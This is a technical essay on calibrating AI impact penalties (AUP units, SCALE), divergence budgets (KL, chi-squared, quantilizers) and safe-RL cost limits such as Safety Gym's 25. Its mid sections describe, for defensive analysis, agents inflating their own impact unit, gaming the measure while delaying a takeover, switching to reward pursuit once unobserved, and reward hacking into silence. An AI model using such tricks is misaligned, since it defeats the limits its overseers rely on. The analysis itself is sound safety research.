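The maximum x is about 0.49 at the default λ of 0.67, 0.11 at λ = 0.9, and 4 at λ = 0.2. Ending the episode harms nobody, but the penalty for it offsets two-thirds of the default agent's reward. In a task that continued after the goal, the same λ would allow about three times as much impact.

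No single λ gave the model-free agent the best outcome in all five environments. It left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it couldn't complete the other environments. This happened because the one-step comparison described earlier gives disabling the switch an impact of only 1. Dividing by SCALE, which is 249 in that example, gives about 0.4%. Normalization can't fix this because the numerator leaves out the effect.

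These experiments used λ, but the older idea of counting units remained. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a short announcement of the work, reports experimental support for setting the level of impact by raising N step by step.

### Larger environments without a unit

The next experiments, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), dropped the divisor and applied AUP to SafeLife, where patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. The reward did not depend on patterns of green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those patterns.

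The environment had billions of possible states, so the researchers couldn't assign a random reward to each one. Instead, they had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could earn this reward and 3.9 million steps learning its task with the penalty. During the last phase, λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 to give the agent time to learn the task first. An agent that meets a large penalty early may settle on inaction before it finds a careful way to work.

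The researchers tuned their settings on only one task and used them on all four. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm run without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, compared with no penalty | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns (tuned on this task) | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
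| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, so λ = 0.1 transferred well enough to be useful. But the size of the reduction varied widely, even within the first task, where the default settings left 28% of the side effects in one set of runs and just over half in another.

The missing unit may explain some of this variation. The network's output has no fixed scale, and Turner and colleagues note that auxiliary reward is not comparable across SafeLife trials. If one network's outputs are twice as large as another's, λ = 0.1 is twice as strict for the first. Scale may also explain the much smaller λ, 0.001, that the paper lists for a second version of AUP. That version computed its auxiliary reward from a random weighting of the screen instead of using the network. A weighted sum over many points on the screen is probably much larger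 than the network's single output, though the paper doesn't give a reason for the smaller λ.

The researchers also tried final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on the first task. At 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. The gridworld agents also failed at their task when λ was too high, but there the designer could derive the threshold from SCALE. In SafeLife the researchers had to find the threshold by experiment, and it would presumably change with the auxiliary reward.

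A third type of agent in the study had a penalty with an obvious physical unit, roughly one point for each cell that differed from its starting value. A limit in changed cells is easy to understand, but that is little help if the measure penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. On the tasks where the world was otherwise static, this agent did well on side effects but usually earned less reward. On the task where new cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

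In the 2022 thesis, Turner presents both the gridworld and the SafeLife results as demonstrations of AUP, but the results do not settle which unit to use. Overman and Bayati's 2026 extension of AUP also uses no divisor.

### When the unit is close to zero

Because ImpactUnit is a divisor, a very small value makes the measured impact of every other action very large. If ImpactUnit fell to 0.001, painting the square in the earlier example would count as 250 units. The agent would then do nothing, which also happens when N is too small, so designers would need a log of ImpactUnit to tell the two problems apart.

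The 1.01 rule for a unit of exactly zero serves partly as an alarm. Suppose the agent becomes certain that someone will switch it off before its planning period ends, whatever it does. All its long-term attainable utilities are then zero and no action can change them, so even a catastrophic plan would have no long-term penalty. The reference action's long-term penalty is also zero, which triggers the rule and stops the agent. *Towards a New Impact Measure* recommends that the agent signal when this happens so that its operators can take it offline. The rule also stops a hypothetical agent with perfect control over every particle, because it could reverse anything and no action would change what it can achieve.

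A unit that is tiny but not zero doesn't trigger the rule. Keeping the smallest reading ever adds to the problem, because one low estimate permanently tightens the limit. Suppose the readings for 50 similar actions are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average reading is 0.5, but the smallest of the 50 averages about 0.02. After 100 steps the agent has 5,000 readings, and the smallest averages about 0.0002. Real estimates would probably be less noisy, but any noise pushes the minimum down over time.

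One commenter on the proposal thought that taking the minimum made the agent much more likely to be unable to do anything. Turner agreed that designers would probably want to avoid this, but said that the first priority had been to rule out bad actions and that loosening the method later shouldn't be too hard. A low quantile of recent readings, such as the tenth percentile, would be less sensitive to a single bad estimate, but it would also let the unit rise again, giving the agent more opportunity to manipulate it.

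### When the reference action is unlike the task

The same commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* raised a more basic objection. People may understand and accept the paperclip device but become slightly more likely to switch the agent off if it does anything else. Since being switched off removes all of the agent's attainable utility, even a slight change in that probability counts as impact. The agent could then make paperclips but do nothing else.

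Even a small change in the probability of shutdown can add many units to an action's penalty. Suppose the agent can fully achieve every auxiliary goal while it is on and none of them once it is off. An action that changes the probability of shutdown by one percentage point then has a penalty of 0.01. If the unit is the impact of making one paperclip, and the resources used are worth 0.0001, that penalty equals 100 units, even if the action is otherwise harmless. The unit doesn't include any change in the probability of shutdown, because the agent calculates it only for the moment after the action, before people have had time to respond.

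Turner originally thought this sensitivity might be useful because it would steer the agent towards actions that people approve of. In reply to the objection, Turner accepted that it might be too restrictive and was undecided about whether it was good overall. According to a later comment on the proposal, a reformulated long-term penalty removes this source of noise.

The mismatch can also make the unit too large. If the auxiliary goals include every computable utility function, some of them reward having taken one action instead of another. Every action except the no-op then has some minimum penalty, even if it changes nothing important. Dividing by ImpactUnit doesn't remove this minimum, although the proposal relies on ImpactUnit to compensate for it because the reference action has the same minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.01, a paperclip adds 0.001 and a disastrous action adds 0.5. Without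 the minimum, the disastrous action's penalty would be 500 units. With it, the penalty is 0.51/0.011, or about 46 units, so an N of 50 would no longer rule the action out. Subtracting the minimum from both penalties before dividing would solve the problem, if the designer could estimate it.

A designer can check the unit by using it to compute the impact of several ordinary actions they already consider acceptable. If tightening a bolt, sounding a horn and rolling forward a metre score 1, 3 and 4,000 units, at least one of the scores depends on something the designer did not intend to measure.

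### When the agent can change its own unit

An agent that makes the paperclip device more wasteful increases its impact unit, which loosens its limit. In the paint example, doubling ImpactUnit from 0.5 to 1 halves the measured impact of painting, from 0.5 units to 0.25. The 1.01 penalty is meant to prevent this by blocking any action that the agent expects to increase the unit.

The commenter asked how to identify such actions. Turner proposed including any action that strictly increases the expected penalty of the reference action. The commenter replied that this would rule out about half of all actions, since almost everything an agent does moves the estimate slightly up or down, and Turner called this a great point. Allowing small increases would spare most of these actions, but the designer would have to choose a tolerance, and many small increases could add up. Using the smallest value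 of the unit calculated so far is a more robust defence, because later inflation can't raise that minimum, though it can keep it from falling further.

SCALE has a similar weakness. Suppose the paint robot triples its total attainable utility from 24 to 72, while a spill still changes the total by 5. The reading for a spill drops from 0.21 to 0.07. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so tripling the total in one action has a reading of 48/24 = 2. But if the robot makes the same gain in many small steps, the divisor grows along the way and the readings add up to only ln 3, or about 1.1. Over eight spills, the lower readings more than offset this penalty.

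Some ways of gaming the measure work whatever the unit. Another commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* imagined an agent that needs 100 steps to seize control. Normally each step would bring it closer to control than waiting would, and the difference would count as impact. So the agent first builds a device that delays it by one step whenever it acts. Acting and waiting then leave it equally far from control, so the measured impact of each step is zero, and dividing by any unit still gives zero. The proposal's general answer to such tricks is an extra test that gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects of completing its task. The test was a conjecture, and Turner listed whether it is sufficient as an open question.

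### When the agent becomes more capable

As an agent gains resources, making one paperclip uses a smaller share of them. Suppose attainable utility falls in proportion to the share of its energy that the agent uses. With 100 joules available, a one-joule paperclip has an impact of 0.01, and a five-joule job measures 5 units. With 10,000 joules, the paperclip's impact is 0.0001, but the job still measures 5 units because its impact shrinks by the same factor. Turner expected this to happen in general, but some impacts don't depend on resources. Painting the square rules out one goal in four however much energy the agent has, so its penalty stays at 0.25 and its size rises from 25 units to 2,500. A limit between those two values would allow the agent to paint before it gained the energy but not afterward.

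Even a perfectly stable unit wouldn't limit how much a more capable agent produces. Turner considered an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware and expected its impact budget to stay roughly the same, because the agent keeps re-estimating the unit. But the agent might make many times as many paperclips by using that budget more efficiently, since N limits how much the agent changes what it could achieve rather than its output.

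With SCALE, greater capability tends to loosen the limit instead, because the divisor grows with the agent's abilities and a change of the same absolute size becomes a smaller fraction. The problem is worst near the top of the range, where a small numerical gain may represent a great deal of power. For example, an agent might raise its chance of success from 50% to 90% without taking resources from other people, but have to take them to reach 99%.

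In a later review of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner restated the central idea as penalizing an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. One version of AUP along these lines replaces SCALE with the amount the agent would lose by waiting one step. Suppose the agent could achieve 0.99 of its goal by acting well and 0.98 after a pause. The 0.01 difference is about 1% of SCALE but 100% of the new divisor, so the penalty stays large even when the absolute differences are tiny. However, the best action has a reading of about 1 whenever it earns no immediate reward, whether the agent is painting one square or taking over the factory. This divisor measures how closely the agent follows its best plan, so a designer who wants to permit small jobs and forbid large ones would still need another way to tell them apart.

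## Setting a divergence budget by the risk it permits

To work out how much harm a divergence budget in nats permits, a designer also needs to know how often the harm happens under the reference policy. The trusted paint robot takes the short way one time in ten. A robot that splits evenly between the two routes takes it five times as often, and its divergence from the trusted robot is 0.51 nats. The same 0.51 nats would let a robot raise the chance of a one-in-a-million accident to about 5%, a 50,000-fold increase.

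### From nats to a probability of harm

Let p be the probability that the harm occurs at some point in an episode under the reference policy, and x the probability under the agent. Sort all possible episodes into two groups, harmful and harmless. Merging outcomes into groups can never increase a KL divergence (a fact known as the data-processing inequality), so a budget of ε nats for the whole episode implies:

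$$\mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,p)=x\ln\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

The left side is zero at x = p and grows as x rises above p. The largest x that satisfies the inequality is therefore the most risk the budget permits. No simple formula gives that x, but a few lines of code can find it. For p = one in a million, the results are:

| Budget for the whole episode | Highest permitted probability of harm |
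|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 76% |
| 20 nats | 100% |

One nat permits this much risk because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. At x = 9.5%, the harm is 95,000 times as likely as before, but the logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5, and it is weighted by the 9.5% probability that the harm occurs. That contributes 1.09 nats, and the second term subtracts 0.09, for a total of about 1 nat.

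An agent reaches these worst cases only by making every harmful episode more likely by the same factor and changing nothing else. Most agents use their nats on the task instead. But a badly specified reward can favour the harm itself, so a safety budget has to cover that case.

### Limiting the ratio instead

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the reference policy's relative proportions. With q = 0.01 it chooses among the best 1%. Each action in that group becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the agent never takes the others. No action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so for any cost c(a) that is never negative:

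$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a)$$

Jessica Taylor proved this bound while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense. The designer needs to know only that the reference policy rarely incurs the cost, not what the cost is. If the reference policy causes an accident once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand.

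This quantilizer still diverges from the reference policy by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, because everything it does is 100 times as likely as under that policy. A KL budget large enough to allow this quantilizer would also allow other policies that cause the accident 38% of the time.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to get a similar guarantee. The agent draws n actions from the reference policy and takes the one with the highest reward. It can choose a harmful action only if one is among the n draws, which has a probability of at most n times p, so best-of-100 also multiplies the risk by at most 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the policy's divergence from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100.

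The bound can fail when costs can be negative. Suppose half the reference policy's actions each do 10 units of unrecorded harm and the other half each prevent 10 units, so the average harm is zero. If the harmful half happens to earn more reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and does 10 units of harm, even though the bound, twice the average, is zero. Carey (2019) proves more generally, in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, that when the unrecorded part of the designer's goal can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only an exact copy of the demonstrated behaviour has a performance guarantee. Counting harms without offsetting them against benefits avoids the problem.

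Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel and stay up. The quantilizers scored higher than fully optimized agents on the designer's true measure in all three tasks. One quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

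### Comparing KL, chi-squared and maximum-ratio limits

Between the two lies the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1. A limit C on it converts into risk with a formula:

$$\frac{(x-p)^2}{p(1-p)}\le C\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x\le p+\sqrt{C\,p(1-p)}$$

The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99. Suppose a designer sets each type of limit just high enough to permit this quantilizer. The table shows the most harm that any policy within each limit could cause.

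| Reference policy's risk | KL at most 4.6 nats | Chi-squared at most 99 | Ratio at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 75% | 32% | 10% |
| One in a million | 38% | 1% | 0.01% |
| One in a billion | 25% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |

The type of divergence matters as much as the size of the budget, and it also determines how much a designer gains from a safer reference policy. Cutting the reference policy's risk from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the permitted risk a thousandfold under the ratio limit and about 32-fold under the chi-squared limit, but only from 38% to 25% under the KL limit.

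A limit on chi-squared divergence also limits KL divergence, because KL never exceeds chi-squared. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this inequality and argues that chi-squared protects better against overoptimizing a learned reward. A KL limit doesn't imply a chi-squared limit, since a policy can have a small KL divergence and an enormous chi-squared divergence.

The gap between the types widens further when accidents vary in severity. A one-in-a-million accident that does a million units of damage adds 1 unit to the reference policy's expected damage. A budget of 1 nat lets that contribution rise to about 95,000 units. A one-in-a-billion accident that does a billion units of damage also adds 1 unit under the reference policy, but the same budget lets it rise to about 59 million. A KL budget therefore limits how often a given accident happens but does not cap expected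 damage when rare accidents can be arbitrarily bad. A ratio limit of 100 caps the expected damage at 100 units in both cases.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a parallel result for errors in the reward. If those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without being more useful than the reference policy. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so this failure is less of a concern for those models. For quantities with light (sub-Gaussian) tails, Mroueh and Nitsure, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, show that the average can rise by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. A designer who can defend the assumption that damage has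 such tails can use a KL budget with more confidence.

Total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, is worse than all three. A limit of 0.01 lets the agent cause any accident 1% of the time, even one that the reference policy never causes. A finite KL budget would rule out an accident that the reference policy never causes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a total variation limit the agent raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, which are the ones to worry about if the reward is wrong.

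KL divergence remains popular because an agent can estimate it from its own samples and add it to almost any training objective. A ratio limit is harder to check because one untested action can violate it, so designers normally have to enforce the limit by construction.

### Working back from a tolerable risk

The designer can now run the calculation in reverse:

1. State a tolerable probability of harm for the episode, r, which comes from outside the mathematics.
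2. Estimate the reference policy's own probability, p.
3. Solve for the budget at which the permitted risk equals r.

For r = one in ten thousand and p = one in a million, the ratio limit is r/p, or 100, the chi-squared limit is about 0.0098, and the KL budget is about 0.00036 nats. That KL budget leaves almost no room to improve on the reference policy, since the paint robot could raise its use of the short way only from 10% to about 10.8%. Quantilizing at q = 0.01 gives the same protection against this accident while allowing a KL divergence more than ten thousand times as large.

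But a generous ratio limit is also more sensitive to errors in p. If the true p is ten times the estimate, the ratio limit of 100 permits a risk of 0.1%, ten times what the designer intended, while the chi-squared limit permits about 0.032% and the KL budget about 0.018%. A designer with a rough estimate of p could reasonably divide the ratio limit by the likely factor of error.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) automate the last two steps. They object that designers want to set the risk but usually set a divergence budget by trial and error. In their method, the user states the tolerable risk, α, and supplies a new policy optimized for reward and data from a safe policy. The method caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which can push the final ratio somewhat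 above β. It then reweights the safe policy's records to estimate how often the capped policy would do harm, adds an allowance for the worst possible next outcome, and raises β from a low value until the estimate would exceed α. The user can change α without retraining the new policy.

In a test on designing sequences that resemble biological molecules, the share of unusable proposals rose above 80% without this control. With it, the share stayed near the level the user had set, and a moderate limit slightly improved the best designs, probably because the agent wasted fewer attempts. But the tolerances in these experiments were large. The useful range was above 60% in the sequence task, and the limit was 20% in a second task, choosing data to learn from.

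Small tolerances need far more data. If the new policy makes some actions up to 100 times as likely as the safe policy does, the allowance for the next outcome is roughly 100/(n + 100) for n records from the safe policy, even if those records contain no harm. Getting it below one in ten thousand takes about a million records. The guarantee also holds only on average across situations, and only while the kinds of situations stay the same. Even then, it holds only up to a term for how much the chosen β depends on any one record.

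### When the baseline risk is unknown or the reference policy is unsafe

If a reference policy completes n independent episodes without harm, the 95% upper limit on p, its probability of harm per episode, is about 3/n. A thousand clean episodes therefore rule out only risks above 0.3%. If p is 0.3%, a ratio limit of 100 permits harm in up to 30% of episodes. After only a thousand clean episodes, no budget can guarantee a risk of at most one in ten thousand, because the reference policy's own risk might be higher. Showing with the same confidence that its risk is at most one in a million would take about three million clean episodes.

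A divergence budget also preserves any harm the reference policy already does, so Prinster and colleagues assume that the safe policy's true risk is at most α. They note that any baseline will do if the user accepts its risk.

Cohen and colleagues study a case in which the people are trustworthy but the reference policy is a model trained to imitate them. Suppose the people never take some action. Finitely many examples can't rule the action out, so the model gives it a small probability. An agent can stay close to the model and still take the action sometimes, which puts it at an infinite divergence from the people. The p in the inequality should therefore be the imitation's probability, which can't be determined from clean records of human behaviour.

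Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problem persists with more data. An ideal Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of every program that fits the past behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. For each such program there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens and then pursues reward. Both fit any past record equally well, so if the switch takes 100 bits to write, the longer program always has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the shorter one's weight. An agent can therefore follow the switching program over its whole lifetime with a divergence of at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats. More training data increases this divergence only by using up the simple events that haven't happened yet, which they show happens extraordinarily slowly.

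Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so the researchers also ran an experiment. An agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token (a word or piece of a word), but it was either too weak once the agent found a high-reward strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything. They then switched to a policy designed so that its total KL divergence could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

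With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once the conversation was silent, the original model also predicted more silence. Another language model judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, ten nats lets an agent always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way. The harm was mild, but the agent learned this behavior on a task that nobody had designed to be dangerous.

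A proposed remedy is to use a more pessimistic imitator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people it imitates assigns to that action, and it asks for help with whatever probability remains. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a KL budget measured from this imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for large models, and a cautious version might ask for help too often to be useful.

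### Divergence per token, harm per episode

The calculation fails badly if the divergence and the harm are measured over different periods. A limit of 0.01 nats over a whole episode would hold the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to 0.16%. The same limit per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, which permits a probability of 76%. Cohen and colleagues found that lengthening the conversation while holding the total budget fixed didn't make the agent's silence any less frequent, even though the divergence per token fell, and with a budget of 20 nats silence became more frequent. They advise people who fine-tune language models to track the total divergence.

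Training code can obscure that total. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup for learning from human feedback, in which the reward arrives at the end of an answer and the KL penalties on each token add up to a penalty on the whole answer. But the objective in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), a study of making language models unlearn material, averages over the tokens. Ten nats spread over 1,000 tokens are then penalized a tenth as much as ten nats spread over 100, so longer answers can drift further for the same penalty.

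Quantilizers have the same weakness, and MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the paint robot spills only if it leaves the lid loose, takes the ramp and speeds up, and the reference policy does each of these independently one time in a hundred. The reference policy then spills once in a million runs. Quantilizing each decision at q = 0.01 can make each action up to 100 times as likely, so the robot could do all three every time. To keep the original guarantee, the robot would have to quantilize whole plans, which is much harder to compute.

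Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the problem in a simulator of diabetes care. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy action by action, yet the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They propose measuring divergence between occupancy measures, which record the share of time (discounted for delay) that a policy spends taking each action in each state. They also use chi-squared instead of KL. The table gives the true reward in four simulated environments, where higher is better.

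| Environment | Reference policy | KL per action | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Watering tomatoes (gridworld) | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In glucose control, nearly all the gain came from comparing the states visited, and changing the type of divergence added little. The reverse was true in the gridworld. Both comparisons make the methods look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally have.

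Their theory gives a way to choose the chi-squared limit, but it protects overall performance instead of capping a particular harm. Let ρ be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one under the reference policy, and let g be the agent's gain in flawed reward, in standard deviations. The agent is certain to do better than the reference policy on the true reward if:

$$\chi^2<\frac{g^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

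With a correlation ρ of 0.8 and a gain of one standard deviation, the limit is about 2.8. The designer now has to estimate ρ instead of p, and ρ is a correlation with a reward that nobody has written down.

Occupancy also measures the fraction of time spent in a state, not the fraction of episodes that reach it. If the reference policy spends a millionth of its time in harmful states, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets the agent spend about 0.1% of its time there. Ignoring discounting, that is an average of one harmful step per 1,000-step episode.

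### KL targets in language-model training

Language-model developers have used numerical KL targets since at least 2019, but not to limit risk. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty weight could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore steered the divergence to a target by adjusting the weight during training, much as Lagrangian methods do, by at most 2% per update. Such a controller also weakens the penalty when the divergence is below the target, so it pushes the agent towards the target instead of only capping its divergence. One of their targets was 8 nats for a 24-token continuation, which by the inequality above permits a one-in-a-million event to happen up to about 63% of the time.

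Later developers mostly judged the setting by its results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, compared penalty weights by human ratings. The best were around 0.01 to 0.02, while 0 and 2 both did poorly. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded any run that finished above 20 nats, because larger divergences tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. A budget based on observed failures gives no information about failures too rare to have appeared. A budget of 20 nats would let an agent always do what the original model does once in 485 million answers.

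Practice was divided in 2025 and 2026 over whether to keep a KL penalty towards the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as part of GRPO, the dominant method for training models on problems with checkable answers, and notes that some recent work drops it as too conservative for long reasoning. When the penalty is kept, its effect depends on more than its weight. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports training a model on mathematics problems with the weight fixed at 0.1, varying only how the algorithm estimated the divergence and where the penalty entered the update. Configurations with unbiased gradients consistently did better than a biased one.

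*DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, removes the KL term on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, does the same. A check on the final answer may be harder to fool than a learned reward, but it doesn't score the steps leading to that answer. The KL term was the part of the objective that discouraged unusual behaviour in those steps.

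DAPO still clips probability ratios, but it measures them against the policy from just before each update, so the limit moves with the model. Even a strict cap of 1.2 on the ratio at each update would let a token's probability rise from one in a million to nearly 100% in 76 updates.

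## Setting a risk limit and combining it with other budgets

A risk limit caps a named harm directly, but the designer still has to decide which statistic of that harm to cap. Suppose the paint robot works 100 shifts. It spills nothing in 90 of them, spills twice in each of 9, and spills 30 times in the last. An expected-cost limit caps the average, which is 0.48 spills a shift. A probability limit (or chance constraint) could cap the chance of ten or more spills, which is 1%. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) could cap the average over the worst 5% of shifts, which is 7.6 spills.

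| Spills over 100 shifts | Average per shift | Chance of ten or more | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 shifts with none, 9 with 2, 1 with 30 | 0.48 | 1% | 7.6 |
| 88 shifts with none, 9 with 2, 3 with 10 | 0.48 | 3% | 6.8 |
| 90 shifts with none, 9 with 2, 1 with 300 | 3.18 | 1% | 61.6 |

In the second row, the worst shift's thirty spills fall on three shifts instead. The average stays the same, the chance of a bad shift triples, and the CVaR improves slightly. In the third row, the worst shift is ten times as bad, which makes no difference to a probability limit. An average is enough for harms that simply add up, such as cleaning bills. A probability limit fits a harm with a clear threshold, such as losing a vehicle. CVaR is better when some accidents are far worse than others.

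None of the three depends on how the costs are spaced within an episode. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that an expected-cost limit treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. They propose also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, because they consider a long run more serious than the same number of scattered steps.

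Expected cost is popular partly because it is easy to compute. Like reward, it is a sum over steps, so the same algorithms can handle both. The probability of at least one failure is not a sum over steps, because a second spill doesn't count once the first has happened. For this reason, Ono, Pavone and colleagues developed a separate planning method in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*.

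### Where limits come from

Ideally, whoever would bear the harm or answer for it sets the risk limit. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, imagine passengers in a small automated aircraft who want to fly over a scenic area on the way to their destination. They accept a 1% chance that the flight fails to follow this plan, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The passengers don't have to decide how many minutes of delay would be as bad as entering a storm. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, make the same case for an underwater survey vehicle, because it is hard to weigh a scientific discovery against the loss of the vehicle.

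Researchers without such a person to ask often take the limit from data. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests one method that sets the limit at 90% of the lowest cost in any expert demonstration, so less careful experts produce a looser limit.

Setting a risk limit often requires choosing a second number, the threshold above which something counts as unsafe. For three simulated walking robots, *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) counts a step as unsafe if the robot exceeds half the top speed that an unconstrained agent reached. A faster unconstrained agent would therefore have raised the speed threshold, even if the limit on unsafe steps stayed the same.

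### The Safety Gym limit of 25

The most common limit in this research is 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Experimenters use it by convention with Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a step normally receives a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues, who built Safety Gym, deliberately left the threshold out of the environments because they consider it the human designer's choice.

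Recent work is divided on whether to keep the limit of 25. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026), a much faster benchmark of the same kind, calls an agent safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. The paper states this limit without justification in its description of the experiments, though it also tests others. The same limit applies to different kinds of cost. In one task, a step costs 1 if a leg that should stay raised touches the ground. In another, the cost grows with how far the agent rises above a permitted height, so 25 is not a number of steps.

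*SB-TRPO* (2025) instead sets the limit to 0 for every method it compares that needs one. If costs can't be negative, the three types of limit are equivalent at zero, because an average cost of zero means that the probability of any cost and the CVaR are also zero. But a limit of zero is hard to meet, and the paper's results mark methods whose probability of safety is below 50%.

Even where costs are simple counts, a limit of 25 is much stricter in some tasks than in others. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, reports each cost as a multiple of the limit. An unconstrained agent reached 1.8 times the limit in a task where a four-legged robot walks to a goal, and 37 times the limit in a running task with a maximum speed. If the limit was 25, the agent was unsafe for about 45 steps in the first task and 920 in the second. To meet the limit, it would have to cut its unsafe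 steps by less than half in the first task and by 97% in the second.

The limit also protects less against bad episodes than it may seem to. By Markov's inequality, if episode costs can't be negative and their average is at most d, the chance that an episode costs C or more is at most d/C. With d = 25, up to one episode in ten could cost 250, or up to one in forty could cost 1,000, which means being unsafe at every step.

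### Converting a limit to another period

Dividing 25 by the 1,000 steps gives a rate of 0.025 per step. With a discount factor γ, the same rate adds up to

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\frac{d}{T}\;\approx\;\frac{d}{T(1-\gamma)}=\frac{0.025}{0.01}=2.5$$

for T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99. The table also converts the limit to two other periods.

| Period | Equivalent of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.025 |
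| Discounted episode, γ = 0.99 | 2.5 |
| One hour of operation | 90 seconds of unsafe behaviour |
| 500 million training steps | 12.5 million unsafe steps |

Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps. The 12.5 million unsafe steps hurt nobody in a simulator, but a designer who plans to train a real robot also needs a limit for the whole of training.

Papers don't always make clear whether a cost limit applies to each step, the discounted sum or the undiscounted total. *Safe CoR* (2024) gives thresholds of 0.025 and 0.02 for two Safety Gym tasks, which look like rates per step. Tomilin and colleagues define their problem with a discounted cost but judge agents by the undiscounted total. A designer who used an undiscounted limit of 25 as a discounted limit with γ = 0.99 would allow about 250 unsafe steps per episode.

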